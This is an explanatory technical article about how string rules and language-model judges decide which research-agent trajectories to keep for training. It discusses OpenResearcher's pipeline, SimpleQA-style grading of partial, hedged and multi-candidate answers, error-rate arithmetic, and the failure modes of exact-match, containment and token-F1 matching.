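# Judge errors when short answers are checked to accept or reject agent trajectories

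## How a short answer decides whether a trajectory is kept

A research agent is a language model that answers questions using tools. It searches the web or a document collection, reads the pages it finds, and repeats this until it can answer. Developers often train such an agent by imitation. A stronger model, the teacher, works through a large set of questions, and a smaller model, the student, learns from the teacher's trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer.

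Many of the teacher's trajectories end in a wrong answer, so developers often use rejection sampling, which means sampling several trajectories per question and keeping only those that pass a check. The check usually compares the final answer with a stored reference answer. The checker, which decides whether a trajectory passes, may be a string rule, a judge (a language model asked whether two answers agree), or a combination of both. The student trains on the trajectories that pass, called the kept set. Checkers make mistakes, and each one either lets a wrong trajectory into the training data or discards a right one.

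### Why developers record runs and filter them by the answer

*OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pipeline from end to end. The teacher produced more than 97,000 trajectories, averaging about 53 tool calls each. Lambda's *OpenResearcher*, a blog post from a computing company that took part in the project, explains why such records are useful. A trajectory includes plans, searches, dead ends and retried tool calls, all of which are missing from a question-and-answer pair. Collecting the same experience from people would, in Lambda's words, cost "a fortune".

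Machine time is cheaper, but it still accounts for most of the spending. Running the teacher took 64 H100 GPUs about two days, or roughly 3,000 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning the student took 8 H100s about eight hours, or 64 GPU-hours. A checker that discards good runs therefore wastes the teacher's GPU time, which is the more expensive of the two.

Nobody can read 97,000 runs of that length, but the final answer is typically a name, a date or a number, and the developer already has a reference answer to compare it with. Benchmark designers rely on the same difference in effort. For example, the questions in BrowseComp, a test of browsing agents, are hard to answer without browsing, but the answers are easy to check.

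The short answer is thus used as a proxy for the quality of the whole run, but it is a loose one. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on software-engineering agents, calls fine-tuning on filtered runs a standard paradigm, yet in its manual analysis of 20 trajectories, at most 24% of the steps in failed runs were classed as mistakes. Li and colleagues found that a student trained only on incorrect trajectories scored about as well as one trained only on correct ones.

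### The pipeline in order

OpenResearcher starts from MiroVerse-v0.1, a dataset of questions that need many steps of search. Li and colleagues randomly sampled a tenth of it, roughly 6,000 questions with their answers. They discarded the dataset's own trajectories, partly because the retrieved evidence did not always support the final answer. The stored answers were often too wordy to compare quickly, so they prompted a language model to extract only the final answer from each annotation, to serve as a short reference answer.

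The teacher, an open model called GPT-OSS-120B, then attempted each question 16 times. It worked offline in a collection of 15 million web pages, to which the team had added about 10,000 "gold" documents containing the evidence for the answers. It could search, open a page and find a string within it for up to 150 turns, but it never saw the reference answer. Different random seeds and a high sampling temperature made the attempts differ. This variety helped the teacher succeed on more questions, from 56.7% with one attempt per question to 79.2% with at least one success in 16.

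Before anyone looked at correctness, a format filter removed runs that overran the context length, contained malformed tool calls or never reached a conclusive answer. More than 97,000 trajectories remained. (Sixteen times 6,000 is only 96,000, so the true number of questions must be a little higher, and the rounding hides how many runs the format filter removed.)

The next step is to extract the answer, because the final message usually contains more than that. One question in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, asks which writer Merriam-Webster quoted for its Word of the Day on June 27, 2022. The trained OpenResearcher agent replied with a short account of the entry for "jingoism", followed by separate lines for its exact answer, Annie Levin, and its confidence, 99%. The checker needs only the name. The reply also describes Levin as a writer for The New York Observer, but comparing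 the name with the reference "Annie Levin" does not test that claim. It is less obvious what to extract when a reply contains a hedged answer, which states a candidate but expresses doubt about it.

Extraction can also fail for technical reasons. NVIDIA's *Deep Research Trajectories with NeMo Data Designer and MCP Tool Use*, a tutorial that rebuilds the pipeline on a small scale, describes two cases. When NVIDIA's engineers ran GPT-OSS-120B through vLLM, a program for serving open models, the software put the model's text in the wrong field and left the final message empty. In one such run, the model had already identified the key author in its reasoning. Kimi K2.5, another open model, wrote that it would search next but didn't issue the tool call, and the software treated that text as the final answer. According to NVIDIA, OpenResearcher's own code avoids such failures by reading the raw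 output and looping until an explicit answer marker appears.

The checker then compares the extracted answer with the reference and returns accept or reject. In OpenResearcher, it accepted 56.7% of the trajectories, which left about 55,000 for fine-tuning. Rejected trajectories averaged 71.7 tool calls, compared with 38.4 for accepted ones, so filtering also shifts the training data towards shorter searches. The fine-tuned student scored 54.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection, compared with 20.8% for its base model.

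### Which checker OpenResearcher used

Li and colleagues write only that they retained trajectories with correct final answers, without naming the checker they used. Their appendix describes a checker for scoring finished agents on benchmarks. There GPT-4.1 receives the question, the response and the reference answer. It extracts the final answer from the response, explains whether it differs meaningfully from the reference, and answers yes or no. The prompt tells GPT-4.1 not to solve the problem itself, to allow a small margin on numbers, and to answer no if there is any inconsistency or ambiguity. Confusingly, the same appendix calls the benchmark metric "exact-match accuracy", although the judge is supposed to recognise answers with the same meaning.

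The README for TIGER-AI-Lab's *OpenResearcher* lists a scoring script for benchmark results and calls for an OpenAI key "for evaluation scoring", but it doesn't describe a step that labels training runs either. The team probably used the same judge to score benchmarks and label training runs, but neither document confirms it.

Li and colleagues call the judge's comparison "largely unambiguous and reliable" because the reference answers are short and well defined, but they give no measured error rate. The 56.7% is the measured solve rate, meaning the share of trajectories that the checker accepted. The true solve rate, the share with correct answers, could be higher or lower.

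These labels matter for more than one student model. According to the README, the released dataset has 96,000 trajectories. The kept set has only 55,000, so the release must include runs that the filter rejected. Lambda reports that NVIDIA has since used OpenResearcher trajectories to fine-tune its Nemotron 3 Ultra model.

### What other published recipes use

Most recipes that name their checker use a judge. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o in *WebDancer*, a recipe for web agents. In discussing the reward for their later reinforcement-learning stage, they argue that rule-based scoring by exact match or F1 (a measure of how many words two strings share) is unreliable even when answers are brief. *VSearcher* (2026), *OpenSearch-VL* (2026) and *OneSearch-VL* (2026), which are recipes for agents that handle images as well as text, also use judges. *DiffuPlan* (2026), which trains an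 agent built on a diffusion language model, still uses a string rule and keeps a run if its answer shares enough words with the reference.

| Recipe | What checks the answer | What else a run must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o as judge | Valid format; no severe repetition; a prompted check of relevance and logic |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron Nano 3 as judge | Nothing further |
| *VSearcher* | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge, in the style of BrowseComp | Strict output format |
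| *OpenSearch-VL* | GPT-4o as judge | A GPT-5.4 judge of the process |
| *OneSearch-VL* | GPT-4o as judge, with equivalent wording allowed | A judge of the process |
| *DiffuPlan* | Token-level F1 above 0.65 | At least one retrieval; a valid plan structure |

None of the six gives an error rate for the checker alongside its description of the filter. The choice of judges suggests that developers consider the comparison easy. *OpenSearch-VL* generated its trajectories with Claude Opus 4.6 and used GPT-5.4 to check the process, but used the much older GPT-4o to check the answer. NVIDIA explicitly defends economizing on the judge, on the grounds that it only has to compare two answers for factual agreement and does not have to reason about the question.

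NVIDIA's tutorial describes using a separate, smaller model as the judge, but its code uses Nemotron Nano 3 as both agent and judge, so the model would grade its own runs. The prompt tells the judge to check whether the generated answer "correctly address[es] the question", which is a broader test than agreement with the reference. The judge also receives the whole reply, with no step to extract the answer first. On a trial of 64 questions, the tutorial reports 41 correct answers in 55 completed runs for Claude Opus 4.5 and 32 in 61 for Nemotron Nano 3. Without an error rate for the judge, we can't tell how much of that gap is due to the agents.

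*OpenSearch-VL* uses the same GPT-4o judge to filter trajectories and to compute the accuracy reward in reinforcement learning. Any consistent weakness in that judge would therefore affect both stages of the student's training.

### Counting the errors

A checker can accept an incorrect answer, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. *DiffuPlan*'s rule can make both errors if each word counts as a token. Suppose the reference is "March 15, 1962" and the agent answers "March 14, 1962". Two of the three words match, so F1 is 0.67 and the run passes with the wrong date. If the reference is "Mumbai" and the agent answers "Bombay", an alias (another name) for the same city, the two strings share no words and the rule rejects a correct run.

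Each kind of error has a rate, and the denominators are easy to mix up. The false-positive rate is the number of false positives divided by all *incorrect* answers. The false-negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by all *correct* answers. The precision of the kept set is the share of *accepted* trajectories whose answer is correct. Invented figures for 1,000 trajectories show how they differ:

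| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Answer incorrect | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate here is 20 out of 400, or 5%. Of the 560 kept trajectories, 20 are wrong, or 3.6%, so the precision is 96.4%. The false-negative rate is 60 out of 600, or 10%. The teacher's measured solve rate is 56%, but its true solve rate is 60%.

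If the questions are harder and the teacher answers only 100 in 1,000 correctly, the same checker, with the same two error rates, accepts 90 correct answers and 45 incorrect ones, so a third of the kept set is wrong. Yet its overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, rises from 92% to 94.5%, because most answers are now wrong and the checker rejects wrong answers more reliably than it accepts correct ones. A developer therefore can't tell how clean the training data are from a judge's accuracy alone or its false-positive rate alone.

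### Three failures that look alike

These calculations assume that the reference answer is right, and they cover only the agent's final answer. A bad trajectory in the kept set may be the result of a checker error, such as the accepted date above, which a better string rule or judge would fix. Two other kinds of failure would remain even if the comparison were perfect.

One kind of error is reference error, where the reference answer is wrong, outdated or incomplete, so a faithful checker returns the wrong verdict. Synthetic questions are prone to it. Wu and colleagues built part of their data from simple questions by repeatedly replacing an entity in the question with a description taken from search results. They hold that this leaves the answer unchanged, but a description can fit more than one entity, which makes a second answer correct while the reference lists only the first. They concede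 that some of their synthetic pairs may be "invalid or noisy", and in their reinforcement-learning stage they skip questions that the agent always or never gets right. A stricter judge would make this problem worse because it would reject the unlisted answer more consistently.

OpenResearcher can also introduce or reinforce errors in its reference answers. The model that shortens the stored answers may drop an important qualification. Li and colleagues also searched for gold documents using the question and the reference answer together, so when a reference is wrong, the search favours pages that repeat the mistake. The teacher may then find those pages, cite them and pass the check.

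The other failure is keeping a trajectory that reaches the correct answer in a bad way. The reference answer and the judge's verdict are both right, but the trajectory is a poor training example. *HyperEyes* (2026), a recipe for multimodal search agents, warns that successful trajectories may rest on "parametric guessing", where the model answers from memory, or on actions that yielded no information.

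How reliably a correct answer indicates real research depends on the questions. On BrowseComp-Plus, Li and colleagues found that 95% of correct runs had opened a gold document, so a correct answer there was good evidence of real research. The link seems weaker for their training questions. When they reran the synthesis without adding gold documents to the collection, the rate at which the teacher's searches hit a gold document fell from 29.5% to 1.7%, yet 43.8% of the trajectories still ended in a correct answer, compared with 56.9% before. Some of those answers may have come from other pages among the 15 million and some from the teacher's memory; the experiment does not separate the two. Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus after training fell from 54.8% to 6.4%, a much larger drop than the one in correct answers.

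Comparing answers cannot catch a flawed process that reaches the correct answer, so several recipes also check the process. *DiffuPlan* has the crudest check, requiring at least one retrieval, which a model can satisfy by searching once and ignoring the result. The second judges in *OpenSearch-VL* and *OneSearch-VL* also check whether the reasoning agrees with what the tools returned and whether the run repeats itself needlessly. *HyperEyes* keeps the shortest successful run for each question, which alone would favour lucky guesses, and then discards runs with ungrounded reasoning or no gain in information. It ended with 30,000 trajectories from 271,000 questions.

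## Deciding what counts as correct: partial, hedged and multiple answers

Counting a judge's errors requires classifying each answer as correct or incorrect, but many answers don't fit clearly into either class. A research agent may give the right year but leave out the month, name two people without choosing between them, or attach a wrong detail to the right name. If the developer has set no rule for such cases, the judge has to decide each one itself. A person who later audits the judge may decide differently and record the disagreements as judge errors, when the fault is the missing grading rule.

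OpenResearcher's benchmark prompt allows a small margin on numbers without defining how small. If the reference answer is 200 and the agent answers 180, a judge could accept the answer and an auditor could reject it, and both would have followed the instruction.

### SimpleQA's three labels

Much of the wording in current grading rules comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer so that responses would be easy to grade. A judge gives each response one of three labels: correct, incorrect or not attempted. The team included the third label to measure whether models attempt questions beyond their knowledge. An ideal model would answer as many questions correctly as it could and skip those on which it wasn't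 confident.

One example in *Introducing SimpleQA*, OpenAI's post about the benchmark, asks which Dutch player scored in a particular football match. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that also gives the minutes of his two goals is still correct. The response "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, as is one that names Weghorst and adds, with some doubt, that van Dijk also scored. "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

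*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) reprints the grader's full prompt, which permits hedging and guessing as long as the response includes the full reference answer and nothing incorrect. Most of the prompt's examples concern the names of Barack Obama's children. A response that gives Malia and Sasha but mentions a need to double-check counts as correct. A response with a wrong name is incorrect however tentative the wording, and so is one that offers three possible pairs of names, even though one pair is right.

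That condition doesn't settle what to do when an agent mentions a wrong candidate, explains why the evidence rules it out, and then chooses the right one. Whether such a response contains "incorrect information" depends on how the judge reads it. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), a Chinese-language benchmark modelled on the original, leans towards rejection, because it counts a response that contradicts the reference as incorrect "even if the contradiction is solved". Research agents often weigh several candidates in their final message, so a developer who applies this rule could reject many good trajectories.

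### Where the grader was unsure

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 cleaner questions for *SimpleQA Verified* and wanted a better grader to go with them. To find the responses graded least consistently with the 2024 prompt, they collected responses from several models and graded each one ten times with that prompt at a temperature of 2.0. Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its next word. At 2.0 the choice is very random, so a grader that only slightly favors one label will often return another. The team then read the responses on which the ten grades disagreed most.

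Some of the disagreement was about what counts as correct. When asked who governed Assam from February to May 1949, a model gave the reference answer, Sri Prakasa, but added that his term lasted until May 1950. Extra information of this kind, or a correction to the question, often confused the grader. Approximate numbers did too. For example, when asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour, the model answered 180, while the reference answer was 200.

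In other cases, the grades differed on whether the model had attempted an answer. One model replied that it could find no Colombian footballer with the name in the question. Another was asked how many years a character in *Severance* had worked in his department, and it replied that the series gives no exact number, although the reference answer is 7.

In all these cases, the grader had the reference answer and needed little knowledge of the subject, but it lacked a clear instruction. The 2024 prompt required numerical answers to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference, but a reference of 200 may have one significant figure or three. An answer of 180 passes if the reference has one, because it rounds to 200, but fails if the reference has three.

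This test detects uncertainty, so it misses mistakes that a grader makes consistently. Haas and colleagues don't report how many responses fell into each pattern, or any repeat of the test with their revised prompt. Their examples still show that a developer can find gaps in a rule with little effort, by grading the same responses several times and reading those whose labels change.

### How precise a number, date or place must be

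The old number rule also conflicted with an example in the same prompt. For a reference of 120,000, the rule accepted 115,000 and 124,000 but rejected 113,000, which is consistent with rounding to two significant figures. The example accepted a height of 1.75 m for a reference of 1.73 m, which rounding does not allow.

Haas and colleagues dropped the rule and wrote an acceptable range into each numeric reference answer. They chose the range according to the kind of quantity:

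| Kind of quantity | Margin | References |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and quantities that are exact by nature | None | 89 |
| Most measurements and counts from 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 84 |
| Large-scale quantities above 10,000 | About 5% | 12 |
| Codes, identifiers and faulty values | No range | 16 |

For example, the reference for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 changed from 8,282 to "8282 (acceptable range: anything between 8199 and 8365)". A response of 8,333, which the old grader had marked incorrect, became correct. After the team added the ranges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5% to 58.4%, presumably because of the grading. If so, a developer measuring the old grader's errors would have blamed the judge for some verdicts that followed from the grading rule.

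The ranges still involve judgement. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, yet any answer between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157 passes. For a 105 km cycle race, the team allowed 103 to 107 km, which is wider than a 1% margin (about 104 to 106 km), and a response of 103 km passed. Another developer might choose different ranges. But anyone can see what the team decided, and the judge only has to check whether a number falls within the range.

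Approximate wording needs its own rule. In both versions of the prompt, "around 100k" and "more than 50k" count as not attempted when the reference is 120k, because they neither confirm nor contradict it. Neither version includes the harder case of "around 120k".

The question should determine how precise a date or place must be. Haas and colleagues found and corrected stored dates that were either more specific than the question required or not specific enough. If the reference is "15 March 1962", the answer "1962" is complete when the question asks only for the year, but incomplete when it asks for the day, even though it doesn't contradict the reference. The prompt follows the same principle when it accepts "San Francisco" for the reference "San Francisco, California", because the question asked for a city.

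That principle does not settle every case. One SimpleQA Verified question asks which university awarded a degree, and the reference answer is "University of Massachusetts Amherst". An agent might answer "University of Massachusetts", which has more than one campus. The question doesn't imply which campus, and readers might disagree about whether the answer must name it. A developer can add a line to the rule or, more simply, rewrite the question to ask for the campus.

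### Missing parts and answers that form a set

When a question asks for two things, most graders require both. Under both SimpleQA prompts, "Malia" alone is incorrect when the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. If the model adds that it doesn't know the second name, the label becomes "not attempted". A training filter would reject both responses.

A judge can give partial answers their own label and still keep them out of the training data. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TIMEWARP*, trained web agents on a teacher's trajectories and used GPT-5.1 as a judge with the labels correct, partially correct and incorrect. Only the correct label earned a reward. The filter discarded 11 of 768 trajectories. The separate label lets a developer see how many rejected runs were partially correct, and whether one missing detail accounts for most of them.

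When a question has several right answers, its wording determines how many the agent must give. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions such as "What were the names of the two main factions in the English Civil War?" to ask for just one answer. The reference set stays the same, but "Royalists", which was incomplete for the original question, is now correct. They wrote separate judge prompts for questions with one answer and questions with several. Under the multi-answer prompt, any subset of the reference set passes, but a single wrong item fails the whole response. That rule suits questions that ask for one of several answers, but it would be too lenient for a question that demands the full list.

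So when a reference answer lists several names, the developer also has to record whether they are alternatives or whether the agent must give them all. Ishmam and Marino have the judge compare the response with each alternative in turn, and accept the response if any of them matches. If the agent must give every item, they join the items into a single reference.

Their prompt also requires ordered lists to match in order and lets unordered lists match in any order. In one test case, the agent had to buy three products and report the confirmation codes. The judge rejected a response that gave the right codes in a different order, but the human checker accepted it. The task did not specify whether the order of the codes mattered. This was the only disagreement between the judge and the human checker in their hand-written test cases.

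Synthetic questions meant to have a single answer often need repair. Goloburda and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rewrite 592 multi-answer questions so that each had only one answer. Their annotators edited 67 of the rewrites and rejected 28, about one in six in total.

### Extra detail, true and false

True additions, such as Weghorst's goal times, should not affect the verdict. False additions are harder to judge. Some contradict the reference, as when an answer lists Obama's daughters as "Malia, Sasha, and Susan", which both SimpleQA prompts mark incorrect. Others concern something the question never asked, such as the birthplace of a correctly named person. Haas and colleagues tell the grader to consider only the direct answer and ignore anything else that does not contradict the reference.

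*Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing context in a model's parameters, has a stricter but less consistent prompt. Under that prompt, a response is incorrect if it "adds a false claim", but correct if it matches the reference and adds nothing that contradicts the reference. If the reference is only a name, a response that gives the right name and a wrong birthplace fits both definitions.

A stricter rule would also be hard to apply. The judge in *Cortex* receives the question, the reference and the extracted answer, so it can recognise a wrong birthplace only from memory. It would probably catch the mistake for a famous person and miss it for an obscure one, and questions for research agents tend to be about obscure people. A developer who wants to exclude false details has to check them against the pages the agent read, which means checking the process. Ignoring false details in the answer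 check is more predictable, but the student then trains on any that the kept trajectories contain.

### Several candidates, with or without a choice

The biggest change in the SimpleQA Verified prompt concerns responses that mention more than one candidate answer. Haas and colleagues have the grader judge only the candidate that the response eventually commits to. A response that never commits counts as not attempted, whereas it was incorrect under the 2024 prompt. A filter discards the trajectory under either label. However, the new prompt lets the filter keep trajectories that discuss several candidates before choosing the right one, which a strict reading of the old prompt would reject.

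Prompts from 2026 still differ on these cases. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, a study of multi-turn question answering, Handa and Azad (2026) used a judge that rejects a response if it gives several answers for the same target "without choosing one", which implies that giving several and then choosing one would be acceptable.

| Prompt | Several candidates, none chosen | One candidate chosen after others | Part of the answer missing |
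|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, 2024 | Incorrect | Unclear | Incorrect, or not attempted if the response admits the gap |
| Haas and colleagues | Not attempted | Graded on the choice | As in SimpleQA |
| Goloburda and colleagues, one answer | Incorrect | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Goloburda and colleagues, several answers | Correct if all are in the reference set | Graded on what the response presents as its answer | Correct |
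| Handa and Azad | Incorrect | Graded on the choice, by implication | No explicit rule |
| *Cortex* | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Incorrect |
| Ishmam and Marino | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Partially correct, no reward |

A judge can agree closely with people even if its prompt has the wrong rule for what counts as correct. Goloburda and colleagues compared their GPT-5 judge with a human annotator and found 98.0% agreement on single-answer questions and 99.3% on multi-answer ones. The annotator followed the same guidelines as the judge, so the figures show that GPT-5 applied those guidelines much as a person would. The team also told the models being judged to answer in one short sentence, which left little room for the long, qualified replies that research agents write.

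Extracting the answer before grading can defeat a rule on hedged answers. Handa and Azad told their models to end any reply containing an answer, even a tentative one, with a line that begins "Answer:" and states the answer definitely. A reply may explain at length that the evidence is weak and still end with "Answer: 2049". If the judge receives only that line, it can't apply the rule because the hedge has been removed. Developers therefore need to choose the extraction method and the hedging rule together.

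### One question, ten answers

Two reasonable-sounding rules can differ widely, as an invented example shows. The question is "In which town and in what year did the engineer Ilse Maran open her first workshop?" and the reference answer is "Lindau, 1931". Maran lived in Vienna before that.

The strict rule accepts a response only if it gives the town and the exact year, expresses no doubt, mentions no other candidate and contains no false statement. The lenient rule accepts any response that mentions the right town and a year from 1930 to 1932. The last column uses a rule close to that of SimpleQA Verified, which accepts a response if its final answer has the right town and exact year, regardless of any doubt, rejected candidates or side details.

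| Response | Strict | Lenient | Final commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindau, 1931. | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| In Lindau in 1931, with two apprentices. (True.) | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| In Lindau in 1931, after she left Graz. (False: she left Vienna.) | Reject, if the judge notices | Accept | Accept |
| Lindau. | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Lindau, 1932. | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Probably Lindau in 1931, but I found only one source. | Reject | Accept | Accept |
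| Either Lindau in 1931 or Bregenz in 1929. | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| One page has Bregenz, 1929, but the trade register has Lindau, 1931. I go with the register. | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| One page has Lindau, 1931, but I think Bregenz, 1929, is right. | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| I could not find a reliable source. | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The lenient rule keeps eight of the ten responses, including one that considers the right answer but rejects it. The strict rule keeps two, or three if the judge doesn't know about Vienna. The strict rule also discards the response that compared two sources and chose the better one, though that response is arguably the best research in the table.

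Whether a verdict is an error depends on the rule the developer intended. Accepting "Either Lindau in 1931 or Bregenz in 1929" is a false positive under the final-commitment rule but correct under the lenient rule. If the prompt contains neither rule, an auditor can't tell whether the judge made an error.

### Why accepting lists rewards enumeration

Suppose a teacher has three candidate answers to a question, with a 40% chance that the first is right, 25% for the second and 15% for the third. A trajectory that gives only the first passes the check 40% of the time. If the checker accepts any response that contains the right answer, a trajectory that lists all three passes 80% of the time, twice as often, without any further research.

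Rejection sampling turns that advantage into training data. Take 1,000 trajectories on questions like this one, of which 900 commit to an answer and 100 give the list. The checker accepts 360 of the first group and 80 of the second, so lists grow from 10% of the teacher's output to 18% of the kept set. In half of the accepted lists, the teacher's first choice was wrong. If the student copies these proportions and then serves as the next teacher, lists reach 31% of the kept set after the second round and 47% after the third. (This assumes that the pass rates stay the same.)

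Haas and colleagues say they revised their wording because listing guesses, one of which may be right, should bring no benefit. Under their rule, the pass rate for uncommitted lists falls to zero, and a teacher that discusses all three candidates and then chooses the best one passes 40% of the time, like any other committed answer.

A checker that rejects lists of answers can still reward repeated guessing. Handa and Azad score each conversation by its best answer attempt, which makes sense in their experiment because the user reveals another clue after a wrong answer. But a trajectory filter that accepted a run if any of its answers matched the reference would favour agents that guess early and often, so the filter should grade only the last answer.

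### What is lost by rejecting every hedge

Rejecting every answer that expresses doubt would avoid these complications and remove lists of guesses, but it would also remove right answers from careful trajectories, probably most often on hard questions where the evidence is thin. The kept set would contain only confident answers, so the student would have no examples of how to report weak evidence.

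Rejecting hedged answers would be worthwhile if doubt reliably indicated a wrong answer. Tao and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-120B, the model that served as OpenResearcher's teacher. They told it to hedge when uncertain and measured how often a randomly chosen right answer sounded more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 would mean the wording carries no information. The model scored 0.56 on SimpleQA and, on two other sets of factual questions, 0.68 (NQ-Open) and 0.72 (PopQA). On SimpleQA, rejecting hedged answers would therefore barely separate right answers from wrong ones. These figures are only a rough guide to research trajectories, because the model answered without search and an agent's doubts about pages it has read may be more informative.

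It is also unclear which phrases count as hedges. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings from crowd workers of how confident various statements sounded. Only about a quarter fell within the ranges that the team had derived from its most reliable workers. A rule against "hedged answers" therefore requires the judge to draw a line that people disagree about, and hesitant wording may also affect the judge itself. The test for a final commitment avoids much of this problem because it depends on which answer the response settles on, not how sure it sounds.

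### Refusals

A refusal contains no answer to compare with the reference, so a filter that keeps only correct answers discards refusals along with wrong answers. Benchmarks can score the two differently. SimpleQA's main score is the harmonic mean of *c*, the share of all questions answered correctly, and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If *a* is the share of questions attempted, this equals 2*c* / (1 + *a*), so a refusal lowers the score less than a wrong answer does.

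Haas and colleagues found that o4-mini answered 23.0% of questions correctly and attempted 96.5%, for a score of 23.4. GPT-5 Mini answered only 17.3% correctly but scored higher, at 24.6, because it attempted only 40.4%. A fairly weak guess can still raise the score, since one more attempt helps whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score, which is about 12% for GPT-5 Mini.

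The research organisation Epoch AI runs the same benchmark with the opposite incentive. In *SimpleQA Verified*, it asks the model for a single best guess, promises no penalty for a wrong one, and reports the share of correct answers. o4-mini comes out ahead by that measure. A filter that keeps only correct trajectories resembles Epoch's version because it gives the teacher no credit for admitting that it found nothing.

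The third label is still worth storing. If a teacher answers a question correctly in 4 of 16 attempts, the measured solve rate is 25% whether the other 12 attempts were refusals or wrong answers. Twelve refusals suggest that the evidence was hard to find, while 12 identical wrong answers suggest a misleading source or a reference error, which someone should look into.

Training a student to refuse at the right time requires questions for which refusing is correct. Goloburda and colleagues built 539 of these by removing a key detail from answerable questions. Their judge marks a response correct if it asks for the missing detail, points out the ambiguity or declines to answer. A response that asks for clarification but also gives a definite answer counts as an answer and fails.

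## Comparing strings: exact match, normalized match and alias lists

A string rule compares the characters or words of the agent's answer with those of the reference. It takes almost no compute and always returns the same verdict for the same two strings. However, it ignores meaning, so it rejects many right answers that are worded differently from the reference and accepts some wrong ones that look similar to it.

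### Exact match, normalization and alias sets

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference, so an extra full stop makes "15 March 1962." fail against "15 March 1962". False positives are rare but possible, since two things can share a name. Suppose a question asks in which city John Harvard went to college, and the reference is "Cambridge", meaning the English city. An agent that confuses his university with the one named after him may conclude that he studied in Cambridge, Massachusetts. If the extraction step shortens this to "Cambridge", exact match accepts the wrong answer.

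Most published "exact match" scores use normalized match. The usual code converts both strings to lower case, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapses repeated white space, so "The Beatles." becomes "beatles". It then tests whether the two results are identical.

Normalization doesn't change word order or spelling, so "March 15, 1962" still doesn't match "15 March 1962", and "Moammar Qaddafi" doesn't match "Muammar Gaddafi". It can also create false positives by deleting characters that matter. For example, "3.5 million" becomes "35 million", and "hepatitis A" becomes "hepatitis".

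To allow for other names, a developer can store a set of acceptable strings for each question. If *s* is the agent's answer, *A* is the set, and EM is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the rule is:

EM(*s*, *A*) = the maximum of EM(*s*, *a*) over all *a* in *A*

The answer passes if it matches any member of the set. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) gives this rule, with normalization, as a typical reward for search agents in reinforcement learning.

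*What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) uses Sun Life Stadium in Florida as an example. Freebase, a large database of entities, listed five other names for it, including Joe Robbie Stadium and Land Shark Stadium. An agent that answers "Hard Rock Stadium", the name since 2016, would still fail because that name is not on the list. The list can also cause a false positive. If a question asks for the stadium's name when it opened in 1987, the reference answer is "Joe Robbie Stadium", but the checker would also accept the later names on the list.

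### Containment and word overlap

Containment accepts an answer if the normalized reference appears anywhere inside it, which suits agents that reply in sentences. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) give the example "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995", which fails exact match against the reference "1995" but passes containment. Containment rejects a correct answer that is shorter than the reference, such as "Tulsa" when the reference is "Tulsa, Oklahoma".

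Negation can cause a false positive. "The capital of Australia is Sydney, not Canberra" passes because it contains "Canberra". A short reference can also appear inside another word, so "Nigeria" passes when the reference is "Niger". Matching only whole words prevents the second mistake but not the first.

For token F1, let *m* be the number of words that the answer and the reference share, *p* the number in the answer and *r* the number in the reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of *m*/*p* and *m*/*r*, which simplifies to:

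F1 = 2*m* / (*p* + *r*)

When there are several reference answers, the code takes the highest score. F1 ranges from 0 to 1, so a filter needs a threshold, such as the 0.65 used in *DiffuPlan*.

Kamalloo and colleagues mention the reference "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and the answer "B. R. Ambedkar". Each has three words and they share one, so F1 is 2/6, or 0.33, and *DiffuPlan*'s threshold would reject a correct answer. The reference "University of Massachusetts Amherst" and the answer "University of Massachusetts Boston" share three of four words, so F1 is 6/8, or 0.75, and the threshold would accept the wrong campus. F1 also ignores word order, so "Italy beat Brazil" scores a perfect 1 against "Brazil beat Italy".

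The effect of a threshold depends on the lengths of the reference and the answer. When the reference is a single word, an answer of *n* words that includes it scores 2/(*n* + 1). A two-word answer scores 0.67 and passes *DiffuPlan*'s threshold, while a three-word answer scores 0.5 and fails. The Michael Jordan sentence scores 0.25. But when the reference has three or more words, an answer of the same length passes with one word wrong, as the wrong campus did.

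### Why looser matching trades one error for the other

An answer that passes normalized match also passes containment, and its F1 is 1. Adding aliases keeps the original reference in the set. Each of these looser rules therefore accepts everything that normalized match accepts, plus some other answers. Switching from normalized match to one of them can only remove false negatives and add false positives.

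Choosing the F1 threshold more carefully doesn't avoid the trade-off. Any threshold low enough to accept "B. R. Ambedkar" also accepts "University of Massachusetts Boston", because F1 measures word overlap regardless of whether the differing words matter.

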